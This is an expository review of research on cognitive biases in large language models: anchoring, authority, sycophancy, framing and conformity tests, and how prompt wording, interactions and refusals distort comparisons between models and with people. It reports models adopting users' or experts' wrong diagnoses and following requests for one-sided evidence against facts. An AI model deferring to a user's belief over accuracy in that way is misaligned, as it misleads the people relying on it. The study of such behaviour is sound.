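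*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) tested models with simulated patients who believed in a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points in Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and by 39 in GPT-3.5. The share of errors that matched the patient's belief ranged from 46.7% in Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% in GPT-3.5, compared with the third expected by chance. This suggests that the belief steered models toward a particular wrong answer rather than merely distracting them.

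Even the lowest share, 46.7%, is consistent with every extra error matching the patient's belief. Suppose a model gets 30% of ordinary cases wrong, and a third of those errors match the patient's belief by chance. If the patient's opinion adds 8 percentage points of error, all matching that belief, then 18 of every 38 errors match, or 47%.

The largest drops in accuracy occurred in radiology. Dietrich and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Cognitively Biased Prompt Effects on Large Language Model Accuracy*, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. They used questions modelled on the American radiology board exam, 200 with text only and 200 with images, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the average accuracy for each prompt:

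| Prompt | Text questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| A salient but misleading fact ("anchoring") | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| A hint that the more sophisticated answer is better ("complexity") | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| A confident, expert-sounding statement ("authority") | 63.7% | 14.6% |

On the questions with images, all three biased prompts lowered accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the models must have been following the hints toward particular wrong answers.

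Two remedies restored only part of the lost accuracy. Telling the model to look for misleading cues and disregard them raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 points on questions with images. Showing it one example of a biased prompt that led to a wrong answer raised accuracy by 4.0 points on text questions and 24.9 points on questions with images.

A test in which the expert is always wrong cannot show whether a model's trust is sensible or excessive, because following a confident expert can be sensible. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time (an invented figure). Adopting the radiologist's opinion would improve the models' results on image questions, where they scored 59.5% on their own, but slightly worsen them on text questions, where they scored 84.8%.

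The source of an opinion affects how often models adopt it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) gave five models the same wrong diagnosis with and without a specialist's endorsement. The endorsement nearly tripled the odds that a model would agree with the diagnosis, and accuracy fell to 35.5%. The models stated about the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so it would not have helped a user spot the errors.

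### Assumptions inside the question

A user can reveal an opinion without stating it, by asking "Is this a consumer issue?" instead of "What kind of issue is this?" Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of slant in *Framing QA*, turning 756 situations from law, finance, medicine and household robotics into 54,756 questions. In one situation, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, but doesn't know whom to name in the claim. Legal experts classed this as a courts issue. In the slanted versions, the user asks whether it is a consumer issue, sometimes after a remark about the person's dissatisfaction with the shop.

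Nine open models answered 55% to 62% of the neutral multiple-choice questions correctly. When the slant favoured the right answer, the range rose to 70% to 90%. The effect of a slant toward a wrong answer depended on where it was:

| Slant toward a wrong answer | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question names the wrong answer | 27.5% | 47.7% | 61.0% |
| A slanted premise, then a neutral question | 85.2% | 77.1% | 67.4% |
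| Both | 35.2% | 51.9% | 58.9% |

Naming a wrong answer in the question hurt performance far more than supplying a slanted premise. All nine models did better with a slanted premise than with a neutral question, which is strange if the premise favours a wrong answer. The premises do not seem to have misled the models as intended, perhaps because they drew attention to useful facts in the case.

Kim and colleagues also measured consistency, counting a situation as correct only if the model answered every version of the question correctly. On yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was between 52.4% and 61.0%, but no model answered every version correctly for any situation. On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was between 48.0% and 60.3%, and consistency was between 1.4% and 35.2%. Phi-4 and the largest Llama and Mistral models were the most consistent.

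The zero is less striking than it sounds because each situation had about 63 yes-or-no questions. A model that answered 95% of them correctly, with independent errors, would get every version right only 4% of the time. Many questions were also negated, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", and the models had to answer immediately. Their average was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that they struggled with the format itself. A preference for "yes" or "no" would have the same result.

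In the robot simulations, which used GPT-4.1 mini, misleading wording had less effect. The robot completed 55% of a task on average when the instruction favoured the right plan and 52% when it favoured a wrong one.

### Bias, agreement or obedience

Kim and colleagues distinguish the framing effect, in which a model reasons from a false assumption, from sycophancy, in which it favors the user's approval over accuracy. Their questions cannot separate the two, because a question that names an answer also hints at what the user believes. Tests of confirmation bias have the same problem, because the belief in the prompt is the user's, not the model's. A model that supports the belief may only be agreeing with the user, or responding to what the prompt implies the user wants.

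In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) compared models' tendency to agree with a user's belief with their tendency to follow the user's instructions. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, including abortion, the French Revolution and the angles of a triangle. Every prompt begins with the user's belief and ends with a yes-or-no question. In half of them, the user also asks for reasons and evidence either for or against the belief.

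Every belief also appears in its opposite form, so a model that gives its own view whatever the user says agrees with the user exactly half the time. The table gives percentages of all answers, and the few percent missing are answers that took neither side.

| Model | Follows the request | Goes against it | Agrees with the belief | Disagrees with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6 | 14.0 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
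| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6 | 17.5 | 54.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0 | 25.0 | 56.5 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5 | 27.5 | 47.3 | 52.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 32.5 | 51.0 | 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 51.5 | 48.3 |

Merely stating a belief had little effect. The agreement rate was reliably above 50% only in Qwen and GPT-5 Nano. (The paper's discussion lists Claude instead of Qwen, but its table shows Qwen.) But the test counts answers that take neither side as disagreement. Gemini took neither side in 7.6% of cases, and when it did take a side, it agreed with the user about 54% of the time, much like GPT-5 Nano.

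A request for one-sided evidence had a much larger effect, even on facts. On the triangle question, 75% of answers followed the request. Assuming the models were always right when the request matched the fact, they were wrong half the time when the two conflicted. Some justified this by citing geometry on curved surfaces, where a triangle's angles do not add up to 180 degrees. Without a request, the agreement rate on this question was 49%, so the user's false belief alone did not sway them. Setting the reasoning models to high instead of medium effort changed neither result.

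Following the request is better described as obedience than as confirmation bias or sycophancy, because half the requests asked for evidence against the user's view, and a model that complied ended up disagreeing with the user. It is also debatable whether complying is an error. Someone who asks a colleague for the case against a plan expects a one-sided answer, although a direct yes-or-no question about a fact should still get a true answer.

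Changing who holds the belief would help separate bias from agreement with the user. If a model leans toward a claim only when the user makes it, the model is agreeing with the user. If it leans the same way when a stranger makes the claim or the claim appears without a source, agreement with the user cannot be the reason. To test for confirmation bias in the human sense, the model would first have to commit to an answer of its own and then weigh evidence for and against it.

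### The same test in three languages

Translating a prompt to vary its style can also change the task. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, gave three tasks in English, Hebrew and Russian to 169 people and to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran the models in August 2025 at temperature 1. Each model answered 58 times in English, 58 in Hebrew and 53 in Russian, matching the number of people in each language.

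Two tasks tested availability bias. The first was to judge whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word in the language. The second was to judge whether the letter R, or its equivalent, more often comes first or third in a word. Tversky and Kahneman had found that people wrongly choose the first position, because words that begin with a given letter are easier to recall.

The third task tested confirmation bias with a version of Wason's selection task, in which people have to choose the checks that could show a rule to be false. An airline agent must make sure that passengers flying abroad show a passport. The agent should check the passenger flying to London and the passenger who has shown only an identity card. Someone looking for confirmation would check the passenger with a passport, who cannot be breaking the rule. These are the percentages of correct answers, calculated from the study's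 counts:

| Task | Language | People | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | English | 28 | 3 | 19 | 34 |
| | Hebrew | 67 | 84 | 100 | 98 |
| | Russian | 19 | 92 | 100 | 30 |
| Letter R | English | 24 | 59 | 72 | 95 |
| | Hebrew | 24 | 71 | 72 | 100 |
| | Russian | 36 | 94 | 43 | 70 |
| Passports | English | 19 | 84 | 93 | 100 |
| | Hebrew | 29 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
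| | Russian | 49 | 45 | 100 | 100 |

Grander and colleagues found behaviour resembling confirmation bias in only one condition, GPT-4o in Russian, which did no better than people. Even that finding is uncertain because they coded each answer only as correct or incorrect, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o checked the passenger with the passport or made some other mistake. They also describe 45% accuracy as near chance, but there are 15 ways to tick at least one of four boxes, so random ticking would be correct about 7% of the time.

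The differences on the word task may have little to do with bias. Translating the question changes both its answer and its difficulty. The correct answer is "no" in English and Hebrew but "yes" in Russian. In Grander and colleagues' Hebrew corpus, the word for "no", which also means "not", occurs about fifteen times as often as "yes". In their Russian corpus, "yes" is only about 25% more common than "no". The passport task is the only one of the three with the same answer for the same reason in every language.

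The comparison with people also has problems. Different people answered in each language, so the Russian speakers' better results on the passport task may reflect who volunteered. The models received an extra instruction not to use any knowledge of well-known puzzles or psychological tests, which may have signalled that the task was such a test.

An earlier study by Pantana, Castello and Torre, *Examining Cognitive Biases in ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 through Human Evaluation*, used the same word question. In spring 2024, it compared the two models with 56 native speakers of English, Italian and Spanish. ChatGPT 3.5 answered the question correctly 61% of the time in Spanish, 4% in Italian and never in English. Spanish, like Hebrew, uses one word for "no" and "not", but Italian and English do not, so grammar may explain the difference here too.

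Pantana and colleagues found no reliable effect of language in ChatGPT 4, but their tasks could hardly have shown one, because the model was almost always right on the word question and always wrong on the other two. One of those two asked it to choose between a hike with a 15% chance of bad weather and one with an 85% chance of good weather, or to say that they were the same.

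## Comparing biases measured with different prompts

Papers usually report a bias score as a property of the model, so readers compare scores from different papers. If the papers used different prompts, the gap between two scores reflects differences between the prompts as well as between the models. The same problem arises when readers compare a model's score with a human score from an experiment that used different wording.

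### Shifts and interactions

The score of model $m$ under prompt $p$ splits into four parts:

$$y_{mp} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + \gamma_{mp}$$

Here μ is the average over all the models and prompts in the comparison, α is a model's average minus μ, and β is a prompt's average minus μ. If these were the only terms, changing the prompt would shift every model by the same amount, and the differences between models would stay the same. The remainder, γ, is the interaction, which is the effect of a particular prompt on a particular model beyond that prompt's average effect across models.

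Suppose one study runs model 1 with prompt A and another runs model 2 with prompt B. Their scores differ by

$$y_{1A} - y_{2B} = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + (\beta_A - \beta_B) + (\gamma_{1A} - \gamma_{2B})$$

Only the first bracket measures the general difference between the models. Giving both models prompt A removes the second bracket, but the third becomes $\gamma_{1A} - \gamma_{2A}$, which need not be zero. So a shared prompt can still make one model look less biased than the other. The risk is greatest when a researcher has adjusted a prompt until one model's bias disappeared and then uses that prompt to test other models.

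An interaction may only change the size of a gap, or it may reverse a ranking. Brucks and Toubia's figures for label bias contain a reversal:

| Labels | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Larger bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (chose B over C) | 64.10% | 74.27% | GPT-4 |
| Symbols (chose % over *) | 77.15% | 54.16% | GPT-3 |

Label bias grew from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when the options were labelled with letters, but nearly disappeared when they were labelled with symbols. Asking for reasoning also changed how the four small models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* ranked on position bias. Llama 3.1 8B was the least affected by an option's position without reasoning and the most affected with it.

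A change in the size of the gap between two models is weaker evidence of an interaction than a reversal of the gap, because a reversal shows up on any scale that keeps the scores in order, while a change in size can depend on the scale. For example, if a prompt raises one model's bias from 2% to 4% and another's from 30% to 47%, the second rise is far larger in percentage points, but the odds roughly double in both cases.

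### Two models and two prompts

In Bose's conformity test, where scripted participants all give the same wrong answer, two of the models had these rates on the textbook task without a persona:

| | Blind | Named | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0% | 83.3% | 41.65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.20% |
| Average | 0.0% | 41.85% | 20.925% |

The models have the same rate under the blind prompt, but their rates differ by 82.9 points under the named prompt. The formula above shows how much of the variation in the four rates comes from each part.

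1. The models' averages lie 20.725 points above and below the overall average of 20.925.
2. The prompts' averages lie 20.925 points above and below it.
3. For gpt-oss-120B under the named prompt, these two effects predict 20.925 + 20.725 + 20.925 = 62.575%. The actual rate is 20.725 points higher, and the other three rates miss their predictions by the same amount, up or down.
4. Squaring each effect and adding over the four rates gives 1,718 for the model, 1,751 for the prompt and 1,718 for the interaction.

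The shares are 33.1%, 33.8% and 33.1%. They are always nearly equal when one rate is large and the other three are close to zero. The table shows this pattern, with gpt-oss-120B conforming only when the prompt names the experiment. It would therefore be wrong to say in general that gpt-oss-120B conforms more than Llama 3.3 70B, which is false under the blind prompt, or that naming the experiment causes conformity, which is false for Llama.

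When two studies use different prompts, including the same model in both doesn't reliably make their results comparable. For example, one study might test gpt-oss-120B with the blind prompt and another might test Llama 3.3 70B with the named prompt, with both including Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B conformed in 0.0% of trials under each prompt, so a careful reader would conclude that the prompts had the same effect on conformity and that the two larger models, at 0.0% and 0.4%, hardly differed. That conclusion is justified only if the prompt affects every model alike.

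The equal split of variation between model, prompt and interaction also depends on which prompts are in the table. Under the named prompt that adds an agreeable persona, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% of trials and Llama 3.3 70B in 46.2%. Replacing the blind prompt with this one raises the model's share of the variation to about 80%, with 16% from the prompt and 5% from the interaction. A statement that "most of the variation comes from the model" should therefore include a list of the prompts compared.

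Such interactions also occur with biases other than conformity. Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models and found that the effect of a more detailed prompt depended on both the type of model and the bias.

### Why more runs do not help

Repeating a prompt accounts for variation between a model's answers to the same text, which can be large. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models tasks from cognitive psychology in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, and the models often answered the same task inconsistently. Repetition doesn't account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of wording, since another experimenter would have written the prompt differently.

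In a 2026 article in *Electronics*, Pagliaro measured eleven biases in eight models with pairs of control and treatment prompts, and separated the variation due to wording from the variation due to sampling. According to Bose, wording caused more variation than sampling for most of the biases. Many noticeable effects were significant in an analysis of individual trials but not in a cautious test that compared whole wordings.

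If an experimenter tests $K$ wordings with $R$ runs each, the standard error of the average score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{K R}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the spread of the true scores between wordings and $\sigma_r$ the spread between single runs. More runs shrink the second term only. Suppose framing scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the model picks the sure option about half the time. These invented figures give:

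| Wordings | Runs per wording, in each frame | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13.9 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 12.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4.4 points |

Increasing the runs of one wording from a hundred to ten thousand barely improves the estimate of a bias. Spreading the original hundred runs over ten wordings improves it considerably. This takes no extra runs, but researchers have to write the wordings and check that each keeps the trigger for the bias intact.

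The same arithmetic explains how one data set can pass one of Pagliaro's two tests and fail the other. For example, five wordings, each with 200 runs per frame, might give framing scores of 2, 5, 12, 20 and 31 points, an average of 14. Treating each wording as a single observation gives a 95% interval from −0.6 to 28.6, which includes zero. Treating all the runs as independent gives an interval of about 9.6 to 18.4. The narrow interval applies only to the model's average framing effect over these five wordings. Claims about "the framing effect in model X" need the wide interval because they also cover other wordings of the same kind.

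Something similar happens when models stand in for survey respondents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, gave eleven models the profiles of real people and asked for each person's answer to questions such as which party they preferred. They compared the simulated answers $P$ with the real ones $Q$ by

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_g \lvert P(g) - Q(g) \rvert$$

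which is 0 if every option has the same share in both and 1 if the two groups never give the same answer. Simulating more people made the distance fall, but it levelled off above zero after about 50 to 100 people. Random samples of the real respondents kept getting closer to the full group as they grew. In small samples even the ranking of the models was unstable. The extra people removed the noise and left the models' systematic error, just as extra runs leave the error due to a wording.

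### Pooling answers over many prompts

If one prompt cannot be neutral, an experimenter can use many and combine the answers. Brucks and Toubia did this with the 32 prompts of their similarity task. For each of the 180 trios of sets, they counted how many prompts led the model to pick the second set as closer to the first and how many led it to pick the third, then took the majority answer. Some individual prompts had led the model to pick the second set every time, but the majority answer was the second set in only 50.01% of cases for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1.

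Most of this success comes from the design. For every prompt that prints the second set first and labels it B, another prints the third set first and labels it B. A model that chose only by order and label would give each set 16 votes, so those preferences cannot decide the majority. The decimals in the results mean little, because with 180 randomly filled trios, even an unbiased judge would typically score about three percentage points away from 50%.

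Random choices would also score 50%, as Brucks and Toubia point out. To check that pooling had not made the answers useless, they ran a version with single words and compared GPT-4's judgments with distances from Word2Vec, an older program that represents words based on the words that appear near them in text. Pooling removed the bias and improved accuracy. Word2Vec is only a rough standard for similarity, but the order and labels in the prompts don't affect it.

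The single prompt that produced the least bias differed between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Even with only two models, reusing one prompt would therefore not have minimized bias in both.

Pooling requires many prompts. Each added feature with two versions doubles the number, so five features need 32 prompts and ten need 1,024. An experimenter can run a planned fraction of the combinations, but then can't tell some interactions apart. Brucks and Toubia think the full set is worth running for decisions where bias does serious harm, such as hiring and diagnosis, and suggest software that generates and runs the prompts without showing them to the user. At a minimum, they recommend balancing order and labels, which takes four prompts in a task like theirs. The pooled result doesn't tell other users, who ask a question once, what answer they will get, since GPT-4's worst prompt still led it to choose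 B nine times out of ten.

Deciding which prompts belong in the pool is harder than paying to run them. The order of two options shouldn't affect an answer, so averaging over order loses nothing of interest. The name of the experiment is different, because someone deliberately included it in the prompt. Averaging the blind and named prompts equally gives gpt-oss-120B a conformity rate of about 42%, which matches the rate for neither type of prompt. If only one prompt in a hundred named the experiment, the weighted rate would be 0.8%. The weights are an assumption about how people will use the model, and using an equal average leaves that assumption unstated.

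Averaging can also cancel out effects in opposite directions. Bose measured twelve framing scores in gpt-oss-120B, using two scenarios and three persona settings, each with and without the name. Two scores were strongly negative, four were above 50 points, and most of the others were close to zero. None was between 4 and 53, but the average is about 14, which a reader would take for a weak framing effect.

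For a related reason, Bose dropped a planned "Psychological Replication Score", which would have combined direction and size into one number for each experiment. Any tolerance wide enough to suit five effects that differed so much was too loose to tell them apart. Bose instead describes each effect by its direction, its size relative to people, and how it changes with the name and the content. These descriptions are harder to use for ranking models, but they keep the information a ranking would need.

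### Fragile scores and stable patterns

The same difficulty arises in research on gender bias. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested which pronouns six open models associate with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it included an instruction typical of tests, using every combination of the two where the task allowed it. They measured the effect of changing the prompt as the distance $D$ from above between the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" under the two prompts.

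For most of the models, the distance averaged about 0.5. For example, a shift from 70% "he", 20% "she" and 10% "they" to 30%, 10% and 60% would be a distance of 0.5. Half the probability could move in every case and change the most likely pronoun never or every time, so the average does not support Gao and Kreiss's interpretation that the prompt changes the chosen pronoun in roughly half of the cases. Either way, the shifts are very large. When the researchers made minimal edits to prompts from earlier studies, the measured bias often changed size or reversed.

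Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias made "they" more likely and "he" less likely across the models. The size of this shift depended on the model, and Llama 3.1 8B reacted much less than the rest. The choice of measure also makes studies hard to compare. Counting the pronouns that models chose from a list tended to exaggerate bias compared with reading the probabilities, so two studies could disagree about a model even with identical prompts.

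Other patterns have survived changes of prompt. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), 37 models answered 68 questionnaire items as if they were Lithuanian employees, using profiles of real people from a survey of 263. The models reproduced the direction of the relationships in the human data, which concern attitudes to change, engagement at work and performance. They also shared a tendency to vary their answers too little. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers averaged 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for people. Neither an instruction against biased responding nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap between the simulated and human data, and the researchers conclude that the gap is structural rather than a product of the prompt.

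A bias that persists across dozens of models, despite an instruction and worked examples meant to remove it, is much better supported than one found with a single wording, though another remedy might still work. Language had little effect on the general pattern of answers. When the same simulated people answered in English instead of Lithuanian, the two sets of answers to an item correlated at 0.889, and the average answer changed by 0.26 points on the rating scale.

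Bias scores are more easily changed, because they measure small differences. Changing the gender on a profile moved the answers by only 0.06 of the human standard deviation. A change of language that shifted every answer by 0.26 points would not affect that difference, but one that shifted the answers of simulated men slightly more than those of simulated women could double it or reverse it. So a high correlation between the answers to two prompts does not guarantee that they give the same bias score.

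Wang and colleagues likewise found that, when the prompt contained no profile, all eleven models' answers differed from people's on all four topics, but the size of the mismatch varied widely. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B was the closest model to people on religion (a distance of 0.17) and the farthest on public reactions to the collapse of a company's share price (0.83). A single ranking of these models as stand-ins for people would therefore not hold across topics.

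Agreement between studies that used different prompts is more trustworthy than disagreement, because different prompts can easily make results conflict but seldom make them match. For example, the sunk cost effect was practically absent under all twelve of Bose's prompts, which made abandoning the project the obvious choice, and Pagliaro found it weak to negligible in all eight models. Pagliaro also found little anchoring on factual quantities, and gpt-oss-120B's anchoring index was likewise zero on facts it had learned. The identical order of four bias families in three models is weaker evidence, because all three received the same prompts.

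### Refusals and missing answers

A comparison can also go wrong because the prompts change which answers exist. GPT-4 failed to complete 5.43% of the tasks in Brucks and Toubia's first study, and they removed these from the data. The worst that the removal could have done is easy to work out. If a share $r$ of the answers is missing and a share $p$ of the rest picked the first option, the rate for all the tasks lies between

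$$(1 - r)\,p \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1 - r)\,p + r$$

With $p$ at 63.21%, the range is 59.8% to 65.2%. GPT-4 favoured the first option whatever it would have answered in the missing cases.

Refusals leave much more doubt about the results of Bose's minimal-group experiment, in which the model divides rewards between two nearly meaningless groups. Under the named painter prompt without a persona, the model refused 23.8% of the time. When it did answer, it favoured its own group by 21 to 25% of the points. If it had answered the refused trials with the most one-sided splits possible, against or for its own group, the average could have been anywhere from slightly below zero to a little over 40%. With the agreeable persona, it refused only 2.5% of the time, and we cannot tell from the remaining answers which way this difference in refusals skews a comparison of the two prompts.

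Such extreme assumptions are unlikely to hold, and a refusal may not conceal any particular division of the points. The refusal rate may be the more useful result for someone planning to use the model for a similar task. Counting refusals as unbiased answers makes cautious models look rational, and dropping them can make a model look consistent based on the few questions it answered.

### Comparing models with people

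Most human baselines are single numbers from experiments that used one wording. Bose takes 37% as the human conformity rate, while Soffer and colleagues use 32% for the same kind of task. For the human anchoring index, Bose uses 0.49, Huang and colleagues give a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and the wheel-of-fortune experiment gives 0.36. A model with an index of 0.42 is therefore less anchored than people by Bose's figure but more anchored by the wheel-of-fortune figure.

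Matching the prompts given to models and people matters even more. Under the named prompt, gpt-oss-120B had a framing score of 61.9 points, higher than the 50 for Tversky and Kahneman's students, but under the blind prompt it scored 2.0. The blind prompt is the closer match because the students weren't told that the problem tested framing, although they did know that they were answering a researcher's questions. Nobody gave the students the named version, so there is no human score to compare with the model's 61.9. Showing that models are "more suggestible than people" when they learn the name of the experiment would require testing people who had learned it too.

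Rewording can also change how closely a model's answers match people's. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made slight changes to 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. Human and model ratings became significantly less similar, by amounts that differed between models. Schröder and colleagues argue that models are likely to differ from people on unfamiliar material, and advise researchers to check how closely the two match in their own experiment. The model that best matches people on the original scenarios may not be the best match on new ones.

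A model and a person can have the same error rate without sharing a bias, because they may make different errors. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's tests, the models' wrong answers often differed from the ones people give. A comparison with people therefore has to count the typical human error separately from other mistakes.

Similarity scores are hard to interpret without reference points. On a scale that combines six kinds of resemblance to human survey data, the best of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's 37 models scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that uses no language model and generates answers with roughly the same frequencies and correlations as a set of real ones, scored 0.82. The real answers of the people the models imitated scored 0.89, so imitations should be judged against that figure rather than 1. The models also produced four significant indirect relationships,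 out of seven tested, that were absent from the human data. Researchers who checked only the direction of the main relationships would have missed these.

### What a study should report

Readers can judge a comparison, or repeat it with other models, if the study gives:

- the complete text of every prompt, including the system message, with the model version, date, temperature and reasoning setting;
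- the answers to each version of the trigger under each prompt, along with the formula for the bias score;
- the number of wordings and the number of runs per wording, with separate estimates of the uncertainty from each;
- a table of every model under every prompt, so that changes in the gaps and the ranking are visible;
- refusals and unreadable replies for each prompt, and how the score treats them;
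- the wording, instructions and participants behind any human figure, and whether people and models received the same text.

Where space is short, the table of models and prompts is worth more than another decimal place in an average.
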